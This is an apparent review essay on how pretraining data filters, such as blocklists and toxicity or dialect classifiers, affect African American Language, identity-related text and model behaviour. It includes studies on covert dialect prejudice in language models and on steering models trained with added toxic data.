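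Two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia as the example of good text, which is odd because Wikipedia is mostly in WME. This may be because Wikipedia has many articles about musicians and albums, so a list of rappers' names may resemble an encyclopedia more than the rest of the web. The test set probably contained plenty of such lists, because it used only texts with a probability of at least 0.8, the range where annotators found the least AAL in C4. The white-aligned texts were also about 50% longer on average. The result is therefore good evidence about how filters treat web pages that this classifier labels as AAL, but weaker evidence about how they treat the dialect. It also compares average scores, not removal rates, and the loss at a given cutoff could be much larger or smaller than the averages suggest.

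A second test used texts that the researchers knew to be AAL or close to it: transcripts of interviews, rap and hip hop lyrics, and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest. This is mildly encouraging, since the transcripts are the closest of the three to ordinary speech. But few such transcripts are online, and a filter can only keep text that has already been collected. The researchers conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filter.

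In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) directly measured what C4's blocklist removed. Using the same 2016 classifier, they found that it had removed 42% of AAL documents and 32% of Hispanic-aligned ones, but only 6.2% of white-aligned documents and 7.2% of the rest. The counts in *Data Caricatures* imply a similar loss for AAL, 37%. The blocklist, first made to clean up a search engine's suggestions, includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and that is common in rap lyrics, so it also removes text that insults no one.

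The blocklist also changed which kind of AAL remained. In the AAL documents of C4 without the blocklist, the dropped copula was the grammatical feature that an automatic detector found most often. Applying the blocklist made it far rarer and changed the order of the most common features. Since AAL varies by region and class, *Data Caricatures* suggests that the blocklist may affect some groups of speakers, such as southern or working-class ones, more than others, though the paper did not trace any of the removed documents to such speakers.

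### Quantity and authenticity

Filtering less would increase the amount of AAL, but much of the added text would misrepresent AAL speakers.

Some of the AAL in C4 is song lyrics. The researchers looked for sequences of eight tokens, or about six words, that also occur in a large collection of hip hop lyrics. They found that 12% of C4's AAL documents contain at least one such sequence, and that the share rises to nearly 15% when the pages removed by the blocklist are included. They regard these figures as minimums because the method misses lyrics with altered spellings, but it can also count coincidental matches, since a common six-word phrase can appear in both a song and a blog post. Hip hop is an important part of Black culture, and nothing is wrong with a model learning from it. But pretraining does not identify lyrics as performance, and if they make up much of the AAL in the training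 data, the model may learn to associate the dialect with the subjects and style of rap.

Other documents contain AAL features but probably did not come from AAL speakers. The annotators thought this was true of 51% of the texts with AAL features in the filtered version of C4, and that 70% of these were not written by a human. The rest included posts by companies, one of which told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below", and forum comments that exaggerated the dialect. The 51% is probably somewhat too high, because annotators in an earlier study considered 21% of AAL texts by real people unnatural or unlikely to be human.

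If the annotators' rates held for all the documents that the classifier labelled as AAL, only about a fifth of them would contain AAL by a likely native speaker. That is roughly one C4 document in 6,000. A developer who used this classifier to check whether a corpus met a target for AAL could reach the target with advertisements and lists of rappers.

The annotators also judged whether each text reinforced a stereotype and whether it would ever be appropriate for a language model to write it. In the filtered version of C4, they judged that 24.5% of the AAL texts reinforced a stereotype and 28.9% were inappropriate. Both rates were higher in the version without the blocklist, so the blocklist removed some of the text it was meant to remove. It missed texts whose writers had changed the spelling of a listed word or replaced some of its letters with asterisks.

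These two percentages deserve less weight than the 51%. The three annotators' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.62 on whether a native speaker wrote the text, 0.19 on whether it was appropriate, and −0.02 on whether it was stereotyped. They had no detailed definitions to follow, because the researchers wanted their personal views. With so little agreement on the last two questions, three other AAL speakers could have produced quite different figures. The results of any rule that removes "stereotyped" AAL would also depend heavily on who applied it.

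A filter that reduces the quantity of AAL text can therefore improve the average quality of what is left, if quality means something close to accuracy, or whether the text shows how people actually speak. Collecting better text would ease the conflict. The transcripts in the filter test came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a public collection of more than 220 interviews with speakers born between 1888 and 2005. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) used 48 of the interviews, which contain about 354,000 words. At that rate the whole collection has only about 1.6 million words, while DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens. Recording enough speech to matter at that scale would be expensive and would need the speakers' consent. *Data Caricatures* warns that collecting more text without the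 community's involvement could put people's privacy at risk.

Better detection would also help. De Timmerman and colleagues asked language models to find five grammatical features of AAL, including the habitual "be" and the dropped copula, in 100 excerpts from the interviews. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, reached an F1 score of 0.91, against 0.73 for a specialised classifier trained on interviews from the same collection. A tool that recognises grammar should be less likely to mistake a list of names for AAL. Running such a tool on billions of web pages would be expensive, but a developer could use it to check the pages that a cheaper classifier had picked out.

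### From biased labels to biased models

A filter that disfavours AAL matters most if it changes how the trained model treats people. The evidence that it does comes in several steps, some much firmer than others.

Toxicity filters learn from text labelled by people, and the labels are biased. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. Tweets that were more likely to be AAL were also more likely to be labelled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that crowdworkers had considered inoffensive, the first classifier marked 46% of AAL tweets as offensive, but only 9% of white-aligned tweets. Among tweets that they had not considered abusive, the second marked 26% of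 AAL tweets as abusive, but only 4.5% of white-aligned tweets.

To find out why the labels differ, Sap and colleagues had separate groups of workers judge the same 1,351 tweets. Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the AAL tweets could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% among workers who were told about the dialect, and to 30.1% among those told to consider the author's likely race. Missing context therefore causes part of the bias, although some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

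Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in five sets of labelled tweets. To reduce this bias, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect hate speech while ignoring signs of AAL. It produced far fewer false alarms on AAL and detected hate speech almost as well.

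In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used four methods to make GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, less toxic. All four relied on labelled comments. One trained the model further on harmless comments, two steered its word choice during text generation, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. The researchers then measured how well the altered models predicted harmless AAL tweets and versions of the same tweets in WME.

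The original GPT-2 already had about three times the prediction error (perplexity) on the AAL versions. Detoxification widened the gap, and more so at stronger settings. At the strongest setting plotted for one of the steering methods, the error was almost 400 times as high on AAL. A setting that extreme has little practical relevance, but the trend appeared at milder ones too. Human raters also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 AAL and 50 WME tweets with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models did worse on the AAL tweets, mainly because they tended to change the subject.

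In this experiment, these methods damaged a model's handling of AAL. Xu and colleagues plausibly blame the labels, but they did not repeat the test with corrected labels or filter any pretraining data. Further training on harmless comments is their closest method to a pretraining filter because it also selects the model's training text, but it changes a model that has already been pretrained. Their results therefore suggest, but do not show, that filtering pretraining data for toxicity would also damage a model's handling of AAL.

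### Covert prejudice

A model can predict AAL well and still associate its speakers with negative traits. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and describe the speaker. The researchers gave language models 2,019 AAL tweets and their WME translations. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation began "I am so happy". The prompt presented each tweet as something a person had said, without mentioning race, and the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to words such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as descriptions of that person. Tests with unpaired tweets gave consistent results.

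Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives the models linked to AAL were more negative than any that Americans had chosen for African Americans in surveys going back to 1933. Yet when the prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, GPT-4's strongest associations were all positive. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of AAL speakers and 62.1% of WME speakers. Among defendants convicted of murder, they sentenced 27.7% of AAL speakers and 22.8% of WME speakers to death. These trials are unrealistic, but they isolate the effect of dialect. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

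They trace the prejudice to pretraining data. The web contains a lot of open racism, as well as parodies of AAL that ridicule its speakers. In their account, filters and post-training remove much of the open racism, but nobody designed them to catch the subtler kind, so the model still learns it. They did not test this explanation by changing the data, but it fits the finding that training with human feedback improved GPT-3.5's stated views of African Americans and had no clear effect on its associations with the dialect. That finding would also fit another explanation, that the model learned to link AAL with crime and poverty from news stories that quote AAL speakers.

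If the explanation is right, a shortage of AAL is only part of the problem, and adding unselected AAL could make the prejudice worse. Larger models in the study predicted AAL text better than smaller ones but had stronger covert stereotypes. Isolating the effect of the data would require training otherwise identical models on corpora with no AAL, with AAL as it occurs on the web, and with the same amount of authentic AAL, then running both the prediction test and the adjective test on each. None of the studies discussed here did this. *Data Caricatures* measured corpora and filters but trained no language models on them.

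The prejudice has persisted in later tests. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open-weight models 260 statements in four varieties of English and measured which adjectives the models associated with the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten associated AAL with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin had the most negative associations overall. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige, had better associations than standard American English for tenants but worse ones as the relationship became closer. This suggests that models respond to a variety's status as well as to race. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and only two native speakers checked them.

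Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate AAL and standard English versions of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between the two versions' ratings was larger when the model was given both together, as it might be when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialects widened the gap further, whereas naming a race in Hofmann and colleagues' study had masked the bias. Fine-tuning one model to give both versions the same score reduced the gap on several traits when it rated tweets separately, but did not consistently reduce it in direct comparisons. Neither study covers the strongest closed models of late 2026.

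### Understanding AAL and writing it

Most developers would presumably like a model to understand AAL, but it is less clear whether it should also write it. De Timmerman and colleagues had three versions of commercial models continue their interview excerpts without instructions about dialect. Between 5% and 7.5% of the continuations contained at least one of the five AAL features, compared with 14% of what the speakers actually said next. The comparison is rough because it uses only 100 human replies. Gemini with reasoning on was the best at recognising AAL but used it least.

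The researchers attribute this partly to the scarcity of AAL in pretraining corpora, but their experiment can't separate that from the effects of post-training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a test of reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. The reward models were on average 4% less accurate on AAL texts and often scored WME higher. A model pretrained on a lot of AAL could therefore still learn in post-training not to write it.

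Many African American users may prefer chatbots that write standard English. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that wrote AAL did no better than those that wrote standard English, even when AAL speakers rated them. According to De Timmerman and colleagues, those speakers gave lower ratings as the chatbots used more AAL features. In spoken conversations, though, participants preferred a chatbot with an African American voice. The participants were judging other people's conversations with the chatbots, so they might react differently in their own.

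De Timmerman and colleagues think a model should adapt to AAL speakers without being asked, because otherwise people whom these systems already serve badly would have to ask for equal treatment. But they also cite research in which African American users felt alienated by writing tools that failed to recognise AAL and by tools that imitated it. In another study they cite, models told to match a user's dialect produced more stereotypes. Poor imitation may explain some of the dislike. If so, users might be happier with a model that learned AAL from ordinary conversation than with one that learned it from lyrics and advertisements.

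A preference for replies in WME is no reason to remove AAL from the training data. A model that answers in WME still has to understand questions in AAL, and developers can influence the dialect of its replies in post-training.

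## Word lists and harm classifiers applied to text about identity

The blocklist that removed 42% of the African American Language documents from C4 also removes text because of its subject, whoever wrote it. Discussions of same-sex marriage, sexual health or reclaimed slurs share vocabulary with pornography and abuse, so a filter that looks for that vocabulary can remove the discussions too. Several studies have tried to measure how often this happens, but their percentages have very different denominators, and some of the most striking ones are not removal rates.

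### The list behind C4

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced C4, describes a blocklist filter that removed any page that contained a listed word. One such word was enough to remove a 5,000-word article, regardless of context.

The list came from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations, according to the company's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*. Its staff chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They acknowledged that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures, and they invited the public to add words. This is a reasonable way to filter search suggestions, because users can still type a word that isn't suggested. But C4's developers used the same list to choose training data,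 and removed every page that contained a word on it.

In the document counts that Dodge and colleagues published, the blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, while the rest averaged about 430. One would expect this from a rule that a single word can trigger, because long pages have more chances to match, although some kinds of pornographic page may also just be long.

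Developers have since used similar rules in other languages. *Fietje* (2024), the paper on a small Dutch model, lists words that exclude any document containing them, including "zak", an insult that also means "bag", and "pleuritis", a swear word that is also the medical name for an inflammation around the lungs. The paper notes that some listed words have harmless meanings and describes plans to add other methods, such as classifiers. The filter in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) avoids this problem by checking web addresses instead of the text. It blocks 4.6 million domains and scores the words in each remaining address by severity. Such a filter can let through a clinic's page about sex, but it can also let through abuse on an ordinary forum.

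### What the list removed

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by their vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, so pornography made up a minority of what the filter removed. Other clusters were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The other 69% of documents were not all harmless, because some clusters consisted of hate speech and a cluster about politics can contain abuse.

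The researchers then searched for 22 sets of words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each set they calculated the pointwise mutual information between mentioning the identity and being removed:

PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

A value of zero means that the blocklist removes pages mentioning the identity at the average rate, and a value of log 2 means that it removes them at twice that rate. Words for sexual orientation, including "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest values, above those for race and ethnicity.

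The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents for "lesbian" and "gay". They judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about marriage or dating. Because the sample was small, the true shares could be ten points higher or lower.

Most of the pages they read were therefore the kind of text the filter was supposed to catch. Restoring all the removed pages that mention "lesbian" would bring back about 3.5 offensive or sexual pages for every harmless one. For "gay", the figure is about 1.8. Deleting the blocklist without replacing it would make the corpus more representative in one sense, because it would include more of what people write about lesbians, but much of the added text would be pornography.

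Dodge and colleagues still recommend against blocklists, partly because hateful text often contains no listed word. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) points out the reverse problem, that people can discuss a slur without insulting anyone. A filter needs some context to tell these cases apart.

### A classifier trained on comments

Trained classifiers use more of the context than word lists do. To filter the Dolma corpus, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) trained two fastText models on a public set of comments that people had labelled for toxicity. One model detects hate and the other detects "NSFW" material, meaning text unsuitable for a workplace. Each model scores every sentence, and the filter deletes sentences that score above a threshold. A listed word therefore no longer removes a whole page, and usually doesn't remove even the sentence it appears in, because the other words also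 affect the score. However, deleting sentences can leave gaps in the middle of a page.

The filters removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text at a threshold of 0.4, and between 29.1% and 34.9% at 0.0004. The developers chose 0.4 because they needed the text. They also note that "toxicity" has no single definition, and that annotators' beliefs affect what they label as toxic.

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) tested Dolma's hate classifier on 790 sentences containing queer slang, half of which its annotators had judged harmful and half harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged about 116 of the 395 harmful sentences (29%) and about 25 of the 395 harmless ones, so 82% of the sentences it flagged were harmful. It flagged few harmless sentences largely because it flagged few sentences overall. The most sensitive classifier in the test, a version of HateBERT, flagged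 316 harmful sentences and about 121 harmless ones.

Veloso and colleagues also compared the scores that Dolma's filters gave to slang terms with how well a model trained on Dolma predicted sentences containing them. Toxicity scores were not significantly related to prediction error, but terms with low quality scores were harder to predict. Veloso and colleagues suggest that quality filters may be the main reason queer slang is scarce in training data. This is only a correlation, and very informal sentences may be hard to predict even without filtering.

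### Four filters on the same sentences

The most detailed figures on gender and region come from *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. The researchers searched 102,727 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot for sentences that mention a gender, a nationality or a named person. They looked up the named people's gender and country of birth in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They then ran four filters on the sentences. Two were word lists, one from Shutterstock and the other a list of slurs, mostly racist and misogynist, derived from the Hatebase database. The other two were classifiers, one from Dolma and the other a HateBERT model trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse.

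The table gives the percentage of each group's sentences that each filter flagged. Cisgender people are those who are not transgender.

| Sentences mentioning | Shutterstock list | Slur list | Dolma classifier | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 0.1% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 0.2% |
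| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Southern Asia | 43.4% | 1.8% | 45.2% | 0.9% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 0.4% |

Shutterstock's list has by far the largest gaps between groups. The slur list flags sentences about men and women equally often, and sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people. The researchers attribute this second gap to the list's lack of words about transgender people. Dolma's classifier has only small gaps by gender in these rows, but it flags sentences about Southern Asia more than five times as often as those about Central America. Replacing one filter with another would therefore change which groups' sentences are more likely to be flagged.

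### Flag rates and removal rates

The researchers calculated these percentages on a set of 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The 76.8% is therefore the word list's share of the flagged sentences about transgender people. It doesn't mean that the word list removes three quarters of all web text about transgender people, because the set excludes sentences that no filter flagged.

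A rate of this kind can differ between groups even if the word list flags both at the same rate, because it also depends on how many sentences the other filters flag. Suppose a sample has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the list flags 200 in each. The other filters flag another 200 sentences about the first group but only 60 about the second. The list's share of the flagged sentences is then 50% for the first group and 77% for the second, almost exactly the reported gap between cisgender and transgender people.

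The published figures also contradict the description of the set, in which every sentence has at least one flag. If that were true, the four rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. They add up to 100.9% for transgender people, but to 77.3% for cisgender people and 76.9% for men, so at least 22.7% of the sentences about cisgender people had no flag. The differences between groups could partly reflect how many unflagged sentences got into each one. The paper also gives the size of the combined set as 308,308 sentences, but its flagged and unflagged sets add up to 329,869.

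An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), gives the missing base rates for men and women. It found about 128,000 mentions of named people in each of five Common Crawl samples and counted how many each filter would remove. It uses "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for some minorities in Western countries. The table shows part of the results.

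| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removes mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, as the 2026 audit also found. The relative gap is larger in the earlier study, at about 1.8 to 1. Dolma's classifier appeared to treat women and men almost equally in the 2026 audit, whereas in the earlier study it was about three times as likely to remove a mention of a Western woman as one of a Western man. The two studies are not perfectly comparable, because the earlier one covers only people with Wikidata entries, but the contrast shows that rates among flagged sentences can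 be very misleading.

Filtering has a small effect on the overall balance between men and women. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and would account for 21.2% after the Shutterstock list. The quality classifier, which imitates GPT-3's, would raise their share to 24.7% because it removes proportionally more mentions of men. Most of the imbalance was already in the web pages. The study applied the word list to single sentences, but C4's rule removes whole pages, so C4 probably lost more mentions of both men and women.

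The average also doesn't show which women the filters remove. The most common occupation among the removed mentions of Western women was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing such text is not necessarily bad. Some matches were plainly accidental, such as "married to" and "of white", which were among the slur list's five most frequent. The Shutterstock list's top five included "dick", which is also a man's first name and may have inflated the removal rate for men.

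A survey of 55 technical reports found that recent developers mostly describe their harm filters in general terms and release neither the code nor the results. Audits therefore cover only published filters, and the filters behind the leading commercial models could be much better or worse than these.

### The Central American figure

The strangest result in the 2026 audit is that a list of mostly sexual words matched 99.3% of the sentences about Central America. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* treats this as evidence that filters erase marginalised groups, but doesn't explain why the match rate would be so high. It also doesn't report how many sentences about the region there were, only that every region in the comparison had at least 50.

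The sample may have contained many near-identical sentences from a few sites, such as advertisements for pornography or escorts that name a nationality. The audit also covered three guardrails, models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use, and they flagged between 65.9% and 98.7% of the same sentences. Sexual text could explain these high rates. It could also explain the 8.1% rate from Dolma's classifier if the researchers ran only the half that detects hate, as the earlier study did.

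This is a guess, and the published figures can't confirm it. The confidence intervals don't help, because they are calculated as if each sentence were independent, so a hundred copies of one advertisement would count as a hundred separate observations. Removing duplicates and counting how many websites the sentences came from would probably show whether the guess is right. Until someone does that, the figure is poor evidence about how filters treat Central Americans.

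### Two readers and 500 sentences

The audit also compared the filters with human judgment. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged.

The true error rate of the filters is probably lower. The researchers deliberately chose a large proportion of sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so clear cases, such as explicit pornography that every system flags, were scarcer than in ordinary web text. Dodge and colleagues, who read whole pages that the C4 blocklist had removed, found far fewer harmless ones among those mentioning "lesbian" or "gay". The questions also differed, which matters because a reader may call a page sexual and still want to keep it.

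The students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but two people who both keep most sentences will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the two were about equally strict, these figures imply that both wanted to remove roughly 45 sentences and that they disagreed on about 75, so they agreed on fewer than half of the sentences that at least one of them wanted to remove.

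### The harm of keeping and the harm of removing

The students also wrote down what harm might follow from keeping each sentence and from removing it. This is better than asking whether a sentence is toxic, because it makes the reader consider both harms.

One escort advertisement in the sample reads, "Our call girls in Hyderabad are professional, attractive and provide exceptional service." None of the four filters flagged it, though all three guardrails did. A student recommended keeping it because some sex workers could feel unrepresented without it. Yet the students wanted to remove a similar advertisement for webcam performers because it objectified sex workers. Both concerns apply to both texts. Training on such advertisements may lead a model to describe sex workers as merchandise, but removing all text about them may leave it with little information about their lives. The case for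 keeping the escort advertisement seems weak, since an agency probably wrote it to attract customers. An interview with a sex worker would represent sex workers much better, but a word list might well remove that interview and keep the advertisement.

A second sentence accuses the Democratic Party of using asylum as a pretext to bring in foreigners as part of a voter drive. Again, all three guardrails flagged it and no filter did. A student would keep it to avoid losing a political point of view, but the harm is that a model would be trained on an unsupported accusation against immigrants as if it were fact. A developer deciding whether to keep the sentence is weighing a wide range of views against true statements, and labelling it "harmful" or "safe" conceals that choice.

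Part of the disagreement in such cases is factual, and experiments can show whether a certain kind of text makes a model more likely to insult people. People also disagree about how much insulting output is worth accepting in return for a model that knows more about queer slang or a political movement, which is a question of values that experiments can't settle.

Clear instructions can make labels more consistent without making them neutral. In the queer slang study, the annotators' agreement on which sentences were harmful rose from 78% to 88% after they discussed their differences and revised the guidelines. But under those guidelines, a sentence is harmful if it "defends an oppressive system", and people who disagree about which systems are oppressive would label the same sentences differently.

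Some rules also depend on facts that aren't in the text. People often judge a reclaimed slur harmless when a member of the group uses it, so a developer might want a filter to account for the writer's identity. When Veloso and colleagues asked volunteers whether the writer belonged to the group, their chance-corrected agreement with the main annotator was 0.22, compared with 0.66 on whether the sentence was harmful. If people can't reliably tell from a sentence whether its writer belongs to the group, a filter trained on their labels is unlikely to do so.

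Newer methods can reduce the accidental losses. The classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining* separates pages that discuss a harmful topic from pages with toxic intent, so a developer could keep a history of a slur while removing an attack that uses it. Developers can also make removal reversible. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), the paper on a small Hindi model, describes a corpus of 83.6 million documents whose developers moved the 498,892 most toxic into a separate public subset instead of deleting them. They left that subset out of pretraining, but another team with a different toxicity threshold can put some of it back.

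## What removing toxic text does to the trained model

A toxicity filter that removed only toxic pages could still have unwanted effects, because a model trained on abuse learns to recognise it as well as produce it. Researchers have tested this by training similar models on text with different amounts of toxic material. Their results depend heavily on whether they tested the models straight after pretraining or after further steps to make them safer.

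### Early results with filtered web text

Much of the later work starts from experiments by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, which is small by 2026 standards, on variants of C4 and The Pile. For the toxicity tests, they scored every document from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on labelled forum comments, and removed documents that scored above a threshold. Before testing a model on recognising toxicity or answering questions, they fine-tuned it on examples of that task.

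The table gives results for a version of C4 without its blocklist, as percentage changes from a model trained on the whole corpus. The last row shows the effect of removing the least toxic documents instead.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
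| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

At a threshold of 0.5, toxic output fell by about a third and recognition of toxic text by less than 2%, a trade that many developers would accept. At the strictest threshold, recognition fell much further. The score on the latest round of DynaHate, a hate speech collection designed to be hard for classifiers, dropped from 84.2 to 75.6. These losses remained after the extra training on labelled examples, so a model without that training would probably lose more.

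The fall in toxic output is harder to interpret, because Perspective both filtered the training data and scored the output. It wrongly flags some neutral text as toxic, and a model trained on less of that text might produce less of it and so appear less toxic.

The strictest filter lowered question-answering scores in all seven groups of benchmarks, by between 0.3% for academic questions and 4.4% for questions based on web text. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have scored lower because they had less data. Less data can't be the whole explanation, since removing the least toxic 8% of the data raised the average score, while removing the most toxic 5% lowered it. But they trained only one model on each version of the corpus, so some of the one- or two-point differences could be noise.

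They also tested the Shutterstock word list, which removed about a fifth of C4 and reduced toxic output by about 26%. The classifier removed only 14% of the data and reduced toxic output by 24%. A developer who used the list would therefore lose about 50% more data for very little further reduction in toxic output.

A quality filter that removed the 9% of C4 least like Wikipedia and books improved question answering by 2.5% but unexpectedly increased toxic output by 7%. Part of the reason may be that books contain a lot of profanity and sex. But that doesn't explain why removing the documents most like Wikipedia and books also increased toxic output. If a developer filters for both quality and toxicity, one filter may therefore partly undo the effect of the other.

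Longpre and colleagues advised developers to preserve a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining, because later techniques could reduce its toxic output, but they did not try those techniques on their own models. Two years later, Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard ran that test in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) and proposed an explanation for why toxic data might help.

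### Features that share a direction

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A feature of the text, such as toxicity, often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so a developer can try to make the output less toxic by steering, which means pushing the activations the opposite way. But a model usually has more features to represent than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Pushing the activations along one direction therefore also moves them along others.

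Li and colleagues measure this overlap with a quantity they call entanglement:

entanglement of feature i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

Here v_i is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of feature i, and v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between v_i and v_j. An entanglement of 0 means that a developer can change the feature without affecting any other. An entanglement of 1 means that the feature points in either the same direction as another feature or the opposite direction.

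Suppose a model has to represent three features as arrows in two dimensions. If the arrows are 120 degrees apart, each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If they point at 0, 20 and 100 degrees instead, the first two have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third only 0.17. Pushing the activations 10 units along the third arrow moves them just 1.7 units along either of the others, but the same push along the first moves them 9.4 units along the second. Toxicity would therefore be much easier to steer if its arrow were the third rather than the first.

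The researchers suspected that rare features end up more entangled with other features than common ones do. They tested this on a toy model with four dimensions and four layers, trained on sequences from three simple generators. Each generator arranged the same four symbols in its own cycle, which gave 12 distinct sequences, and they treated each one as a feature. With 12 features in four dimensions, the most entangled feature must have an entanglement score of at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43, however the model arranges them.

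They then varied how much of the training data came from one of the generators and trained ten models on each mixture. When that generator supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the other features. As its share grew, the entanglement of its features fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

If toxicity behaves like these features, a model trained on heavily filtered text will represent it in a direction that overlaps with that of a more common feature. Strong steering against toxicity would then damage other abilities.

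### Adding 4chan to C4

To test this on real text, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version was trained on the same amount of C4, which served as clean text. The researchers added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of restrictions, raising the forum's share of the corpus from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the researchers trained two models on each.

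The researchers first checked how well the models represented toxicity internally. For each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, which are small components of the model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's activations whether a sentence is toxic. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text than on the one trained with none. This average gain was small, but the number of heads with very accurate probes also rose, and those heads are the most useful to steer.

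This is only indirect evidence for the explanation from the toy model. Calculating entanglement requires knowing all the features a model represents, which nobody knows for a real language model. A probe can become more accurate without the direction it finds becoming any less entangled with others.

The researchers then steered 30 heads in each model at three strengths and had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains harmless and hostile statements about 13 demographic groups, while Real Toxicity Prompts contains sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The last column gives the models' loss (prediction error) on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

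| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

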